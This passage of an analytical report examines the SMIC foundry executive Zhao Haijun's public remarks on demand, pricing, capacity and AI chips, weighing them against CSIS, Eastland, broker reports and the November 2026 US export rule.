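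Zhao said in November that demand from Chinese customers had grown faster than overall demand and that SMIC had allocated capacity accordingly, according to 财联社's *中芯国际赵海军：中国客户需求增速高于公司整体需求增速* (2026). With its lines 97 percent full, SMIC could hardly give Chinese customers more wafers without giving others less. The fall in overseas sales therefore doesn't necessarily mean that foreign customers left, since some may have wanted more wafers than they got.

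Higher revenue per wafer also accounts for part of the growth. SMIC shipped 21 percent more wafers than a year earlier, and 凤凰网 estimates that average revenue per wafer rose by about 11 percent. The increase reflects both higher prices for the same products and a shift toward more expensive ones.

These figures don't show how much of the $840 million resulted from US export controls, and SMIC doesn't publish its customers' reasons for ordering. The controls may have led some Chinese companies to switch suppliers, but tariffs may have too, and AI demand and restocking would have brought orders without either. The BIS rule of 16 November 2026 came too late to affect these sales.

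China's share rose by one percentage point in 2025 and then by about five more by the third quarter of 2026, when demand for AI support chips took off. This uneven rise makes it less likely that the controls imposed between 2020 and 2024 were the main force behind localization, because the share should then have climbed steadily. The controls may still have mattered by making Chinese designers the natural suppliers when that demand arrived.

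### Capacity and spending plans

SMIC has expanded throughout this period. In August 2024 Zhao said it would add capacity for 60,000 12-inch wafers a month by the end of the year, compared with its usual yearly addition of 30,000 to 50,000, and that it was asking suppliers to deliver as soon as possible. In November he said the increase would exceed 60,000, though SMIC had announced no new projects that year. He added that expansion in 2023 had been smaller, so the average over the two years was about 50,000.

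SMIC's monthly capacity grew by about 94,000 8-inch wafer equivalents in the year to September 2026, which looks ordinary by comparison. SMIC counts one 12-inch wafer as 2.25 of these, so the increase equals about 42,000 12-inch wafers. Zhao has described demand as very strong, but it has not yet led to unusually fast growth in capacity. Late equipment deliveries may be one reason.

An analyst on the November call put SMIC's initial spending guidance for 2025 at about $7.3 billion. Zhao said spending would be the same as in 2024 or slightly higher, according to Pan and Goh. It was higher than he forecast, as SMIC's payments for property, equipment, land-use rights and intangible assets rose 9.6 percent to $8.4 billion.

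SMIC's capital spending has fallen in 2026. To match the $8.1 billion that Eastland counts for 2025, the company would have to spend $3.6 billion in the fourth quarter, more than three times what it spent in the third.

His revenue forecast is better supported. In November 2026 he said that SMIC's revenue for the year would exceed $12 billion, nearly 30 percent more than in 2025. Revenue had reached $8.7 billion by the end of September, and the company's fourth-quarter guidance of 4 to 6 percent growth would bring the total to just over $12 billion. Any annual figure of $1.2 billion is a decimal error, since SMIC's revenue in the first quarter alone was twice that.

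### Price competition and depreciation

Zhao has often combined optimism about orders with a warning about prices. In November 2024 he estimated average utilization for 2024 at about 70 percent across SMIC and comparable foundries, and he doubted that this overcapacity would ease much in 2025. SMIC's own rate was 90.4 percent in the third quarter, according to its results as reposted by TechPowerUp (2024). Zhao thought new capacity might push prices down, so that wafer shipments would grow by double digits but revenue only by single digits.

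He was right about prices in 2025, when SMIC's average revenue per wafer fell from $933 to $907. But the company shipped 21 percent more wafers, so total revenue rose 16 percent.

SMIC warned in its 2025 annual report that growing demand for local production and favorable government policies had drawn many companies into the foundry business, which could lead to "structural oversupply". Chinese chip designers that leave a foreign foundry can choose among several Chinese ones.

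In November 2025 Zhao saw another threat to prices. Memory chips had become scarce and expensive, and he expected makers of phones and other devices to demand lower prices for other chips to offset the cost. Foundries would then compete harder on price.

Instead, prices rose in 2026. SMIC named a higher average selling price as one reason for its second-quarter growth. Global Times' account of the August call is inconsistent, reporting both that Zhao announced price increases for the third quarter and that the company expected stable prices. Average revenue per wafer then rose 1.8 percent. SMIC expects about half of its fourth-quarter growth to come from higher prices. According to 张, Zhao said the industry consensus was that capacity would be very scarce in 2027 and stay tight until the middle or second half of 2028.

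Depreciation has been a more constant worry for SMIC. Zhao said in November 2025 that it was the biggest influence on the company's gross margin and that SMIC had to keep utilization high to offset it. SMIC spreads the cost of each machine over several years and charges part of it against profit each quarter, whether the machine is busy or idle, so making more wafers lowers the charge per wafer.

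Total depreciation and amortization rose from $3.2 billion in 2024 to $3.8 billion in 2025, and Zhao expects it to rise about 30 percent in 2026. Depreciation and amortization made up about 42 percent of SMIC's cost of sales in the third quarter.

So far, orders have more than covered SMIC's higher depreciation. Its gross margin was 13.9 percent in the second quarter of 2024, when utilization was 85.2 percent. Fuller lines and a more profitable product mix helped raise the margin to 29.9 percent in the third quarter of 2026. For the fourth quarter, Zhao expects slightly lower utilization and a margin of 26 to 28 percent. If customers stopped stockpiling, SMIC would have to spread the same depreciation over fewer wafers.

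## AI and advanced chips, and how analysts read SMIC's remarks

SMIC has acknowledged a role in the AI boom as a maker of AI support chips. Zhao talks readily about these chips but says very little about the processors that train and run AI models, which need advanced nodes, a direct target of US controls.

### What Zhao has said about AI

"AI is a blessing for semiconductor manufacturing," Zhao told analysts in November 2024. "It can bring us business growth in many years ahead." In *US chip restrictions hinder AI ambitions of China's top chip foundry*, Pan also reports Zhao saying on that call that US restrictions on advanced-node technology kept SMIC from taking full advantage of the demand for AI chips. Pan paraphrases this remark, so Zhao's exact words are unknown and may have been milder than the headline. Zhao also said that as other foundries turned to AI processors, many customers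 were coming to SMIC for the other chips they needed.

In February 2026 Zhao said that AI demand was crowding out other chips. SMIC gains orders when AI work fills other foundries' lines, but it loses them when phone makers can't get enough memory and build fewer phones. Phones accounted for 14.3 percent of its wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, down from 21.5 percent a year earlier.

When asked on the November 2026 call whether AI was a bubble, Zhao replied that the industry was still in its early stages and demand remained strong, according to *SMIC says AI chip supply chain will remain tight through 2027* (Pan and Baptista, 2026). "Early stages" is probably a free translation of 方兴未艾, the phrase quoted in *中芯国际赵海军：AI算力供不应求，2027年半导体代工产能将非常紧缺* (张, 2026). The phrase describes something on the rise and far from over.

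The headlines about 2027 omitted that Zhao was citing other people's expectations. 证券时报 reports that he said the market generally expected chips for AI computing to stay in short supply that year, and 张 has him citing an industry consensus. He may well share that view, but citing it commits him to less than making the forecast himself would.

Zhao also expected memory supply to catch up with demand by the middle or end of 2028, because chipmakers have announced more new capacity for memory than for computing and support chips. Computing and support chips would probably still be scarce then. Pan and Baptista report only the memory forecast, although the forecast for the other chips matters more to SMIC.

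IT之家 reports that he said he was sure of two things in the longer run: AI could lengthen the industry's upswing, and localization was continuing across the whole supply chain.

### The chips SMIC does not discuss

In August 2023 Huawei launched the Mate60 Pro, a phone with a 7-nanometer processor designed by its subsidiary HiSilicon. SMIC made the processor with its "N+2" process, according to *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. An earlier version of the process, N+1, had produced simpler 7-nanometer chips for cryptocurrency mining by July 2022.

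SMIC could make 7-nanometer chips without EUV because older deep-ultraviolet machines can print them by using several exposures for the finest layers. TSMC had mass-produced 7-nanometer chips that way by 2018. SMIC could also get most of the other equipment, since few machines were "uniquely required" for the advanced nodes. CSIS cites a Reuters count of 188 licenses, worth nearly $42 billion, that US officials approved for SMIC's suppliers between November 2020 and April 2021. Unnamed industry sources told CSIS that officials denied nearly all applications for SMIC's most advanced plants after August 2021.

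Outside researchers have also linked newer Huawei chips to SMIC. *SMIC narrows Intel's metal pitch gap* (Li and Yang, 2026) reports that a teardown of the Mate 80 Pro Max traced its Kirin 9030 processor to N+3, a third-generation 7-nanometer-class process. The commentator Eastland says SMIC makes Huawei's Ascend 910C AI processor on N+2.

Neither Zhao nor Liang is known to have publicly confirmed any of this. In a leaked letter, Liang wrote that SMIC had reached 7 nanometers, but SMIC never endorsed the letter's technical claims.

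In its results for late 2020, SMIC still reported the combined share of sales from 14- and 28-nanometer chips. Its 2026 results divide revenue by region, application and wafer size, but not by node. Eastland points out that they don't separate AI from other business either, so outsiders can't tell how much SMIC earns from AI.

SMIC's revenue figures by application give a rough upper limit on what it earned from Huawei's phone processors. All phone chips together brought in about $440 million in the third quarter of 2026, so the processors earned less than that if SMIC counts them under phones. There is no similar limit for AI processors, because SMIC doesn't say which category they would fall into.

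SMIC has not explained its silence, but there are several plausible reasons for it:

- **Legal risk.** CSIS considers it clear that SMIC used controlled US technology for the Mate60 chip, though less clear that anyone broke US law, such as the 2020 rules on making chips for Huawei. A confirmation could serve as evidence.
- **Supplies.** If SMIC said which plant made 7-nanometer chips, its suppliers could no longer claim ignorance under the 2022 license rules.
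- **Ordinary business.** Foundries often leave it to customers to announce their products, and SMIC may not want competitors to know its output or yield.

Legal risk is probably the main reason SMIC says little about its advanced chips. Confidentiality would explain why it doesn't name Huawei, but SMIC could still publish a total for all its advanced chips, as it partly did in 2021.

### A protected home market

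In CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell argue that the controls have mainly sped up China's adoption of its own chips and equipment. For decades the Chinese government had pressed companies to buy Chinese chips, with disappointing results, because foreign chips were generally better. The controls gave companies their own reason to buy Chinese chips, since they might lose their foreign suppliers.

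Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market reportedly rose from 25 to 35 percent between 2024 and 2025. NAURA reportedly supplies 60 percent of the oxidation and diffusion furnaces for SMIC's 28-nanometer production. TrendForce projects that domestic products will take half of China's AI chip market in 2026.

This argument fits what Zhao has said about localization since 2024, especially his remark that disrupted supply chains gave some customers an opportunity. It leaves out the limits he described in November 2024 and the license delays of 2025. It also gives little weight to Beijing's role in protecting the market, although the evidence is in the same article. The government reportedly told telecom operators to remove foreign chips from their networks by 2027, and it discourages purchases of American AI processors even when Washington allows the sale. The article acknowledges that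 there is no comprehensive data on localization.

CSIS writes for US policymakers, and this article comes from a program on American innovation that has reason to stress how fast a rival is advancing. Howell is also a trade lawyer specializing in the semiconductor industry.

Xiang Ligang, who heads a Beijing technology institute, makes a similar argument in *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026). He calls the replacement of foreign chips with Chinese ones "unstoppable" whether Washington tightens or eases its controls. But if that replacement would have happened without the controls, they did not create SMIC's market. Ma's article appeared in Global Times, a state-run newspaper with an interest in presenting the controls as futile.

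Xiang relies on SMIC's profit and full production lines, and doesn't mention what Zhao said on the same day about late equipment. He also believes China's gap with the most advanced chipmakers is "no longer wide", citing Chinese lithography machines in mass production. But the new model Ma describes is a dry lithography machine, and foundries print the finest layers of 7-nanometer chips with immersion machines, which have higher resolution.

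### The limits on advanced production

Eastland expects the controls to bring SMIC more business, but he writes that the company has almost none of the advanced-node market. He argues that without EUV, SMIC has to use repeated exposures, which make high-end chips expensive to produce and leave little profit. Each extra exposure takes machine time, and a slight misalignment between exposures can ruin a chip.

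He compares average prices per 12-inch wafer in the first half of 2026, when SMIC earned about $2,174 and TSMC about $8,940, roughly four times as much. The gap reflects TSMC's newer processes and bargaining power, as well as SMIC's lack of EUV. Still, an average this low would be surprising if advanced chips made up much of SMIC's output.

Low yields add to the cost, particularly for AI processors. A supply-chain source told 经济观察报 that China's advanced lines had nearly ideal yields on small chips but needed time to improve on large ones. If defects fall at random and average a hypothetical 0.2 per square centimeter, about 82 percent of one-square-centimeter chips will have none, compared with 30 percent of six-square-centimeter chips. A foundry can sell some of the flawed chips with the damaged parts switched off, but a process good enough for Huawei's phone chips may still be a poor one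 for its larger AI processors.

CSIS's 2023 paper stresses that SMIC's best technology had advanced despite the controls, while its 2026 article says that equipment controls have kept China from going much beyond 7 nanometers. The Kirin 9030 chip fits both accounts. In places its wires are closer together than those in Intel's new 18A process. That doesn't make the whole process equal to Intel's, and Li and Yang, who write for the Taiwanese trade publication DIGITIMES, still class its process, N+3, with the 7-nanometer processes.

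The 2026 article also says that China's chip output fell by 9.8 percent in 2022 "following the imposition of export controls". The main controls came only that October, so they can explain little of the full-year decline. The article also reports that a Shenzhen laboratory has built an EUV machine. This is potentially more important, but a laboratory machine is far from ready for SMIC to run in a factory.

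Zhao's November 2024 remark, available only in paraphrase, supports this pessimistic view better than his others. The view explains SMIC's record sales since then less well. Support chips and localization have filled SMIC's production lines, and the company has not acknowledged any contribution from AI processors. Hua Hong, a smaller Chinese foundry that specializes in power chips, microcontrollers and flash memory, was running at 102.9 percent of capacity in the same quarter. Its chairman, Bai Peng, said AI was driving demand for more than half of its end products.

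Eastland writes for investors and argues that SMIC's shares deserve a higher valuation. His doubts about SMIC's advanced chips carry some weight because they work against his case.

### Guidance for shareholders

Brokers mostly use Zhao's remarks to estimate profits. In their forecasts, they treat the remarks as revealing little about US policy, though they seldom argue this openly. In an October 2026 report, Caitong Securities attributes SMIC's growth to localization and to AI demand spilling over from other chipmakers. It predicts revenue growth of 32.1 percent in 2026, 18.9 percent in 2027 and 10.4 percent in 2028. Industrial Securities put SMIC among its recommended shares for November and expects profit to rise in each of the next two years.

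Brokers earn money when clients trade and often want good relations with the companies they cover, so their optimism is weak evidence. But the setting supports their reading of Zhao, because he speaks on earnings calls to people who want to know about prices and margins. SMIC's Shanghai shares had lost about 13 percent in September and again in October before recovering in November, which gave him a reason to reassure these listeners about AI.

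Much of what he said that day was ordinary guidance that an executive at an unsanctioned foundry could have given. According to 证券时报, he didn't expect to raise prices in 2027 on chips for phones or cheap consumer devices, but he thought demand would support prices for AI support, automotive and industrial chips.

Some of his remarks are harder to dismiss as guidance. In February 2021 he blamed sanctions for slower growth, and in November 2025 he said purchases had waited for export licenses. In both cases he gave shareholders an excuse for a weak forecast or uneven spending, but he also made a specific claim about the effects of policy.

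### The rule of November 2026

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a new rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. It builds on the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which BIS issued to help foundries and packaging companies comply with the controls on AI chips. Under the 2025 rule, a foundry must presume that a logic chip at 16 nanometers or below is a controlled data-center chip, unless the designer is on an approved list or there is evidence to the contrary.

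Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the new rule narrows the ways to overcome that presumption, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent is headquartered. 经济观察报 describes the change for mainland Chinese designers as follows.

| Way to get a chip made at 16 nanometers or below by a foreign foundry | Before 19 November | Since then |
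|---|---|---|
| BIS classifies the chip in advance as not controlled | Open | Open |
| The foundry verifies that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors | Open | Closed |
| A packaging company approved by BIS verifies the same | Open | Closed |
| BIS grants an export license | Open | Open |

TSMC reacted by halting affected orders at 16 nanometers and below unless customers obtain US licenses, according to two unnamed people cited in The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). Those customers can generally still use its 28- and 40-nanometer processes, but not with high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory that AI processors need) or advanced packaging. TSMC is also checking orders placed through foreign subsidiaries and intermediaries.

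The rule doesn't cut off every Chinese designer. ASR Microelectronics, which designs wireless chips, denied that TSMC had stopped making its advanced chips and said that products with a BIS classification could go ahead. New products without a classification face more difficulty, as do the phone, car and networking chips that had relied on the transistor count.

If controls protect SMIC's home market, some of these orders should now come to SMIC, and they could be large. Mainland customers provided 5 percent of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter. Based on Eastland's figures for TSMC's sales in the first half of the year, that would be about $1.9 billion a quarter, compared with SMIC's total of $3.19 billion. TSMC risks losing only part of that revenue, because it includes mature chips and others that TSMC can keep making.

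SMIC has very little spare capacity for AI and other advanced chips. At 97.3 percent utilization, it has idle capacity for about 13,000 12-inch wafers a month across all its lines, and most of those lines can't make 16-nanometer chips. Lin Meibing, chief analyst at the Chinese industry outlet ICTIME, told the Economic Observer (经济观察报) that customers had already claimed nearly all of China's advanced capacity for the first half of 2027. Lin doesn't expect substantial new capacity until the second half, and late equipment could delay it further. The newspaper's supply-chain source expects Huawei's Ascend to dominate deliveries of Chinese AI processors in 2027, with Alibaba's chips second, which would leave smaller designers competing for the rest.

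Moving a chip to another foundry also takes months. Each foundry has its own design rules, so the customer has to rework the layout, pay for new masks (the templates that carry the chip's pattern), wait for a trial batch and test the result. SMIC planned to run more engineering and research wafers in the fourth quarter, which could help new customers, but it made that plan before BIS released the rule.

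The early evidence therefore supports part of each argument about the controls. The controls are sending demand toward SMIC, as CSIS and Eastland would expect, but SMIC lacks the advanced capacity to meet all of it. In the short run, the company may gain more from choosing better-paying customers and raising prices than from making more chips. Further controls could restrict that capacity further, and the US government is reportedly considering more curbs on sales of chipmaking equipment to China (AFP, *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs*, 2026).

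Zhao's view of the rule is unknown. The 经济观察报 article of 28 November quotes him on wafer shortages and late equipment, but he made those remarks on the earnings call three days before BIS released the rule. It is unclear whether SMIC has commented since.
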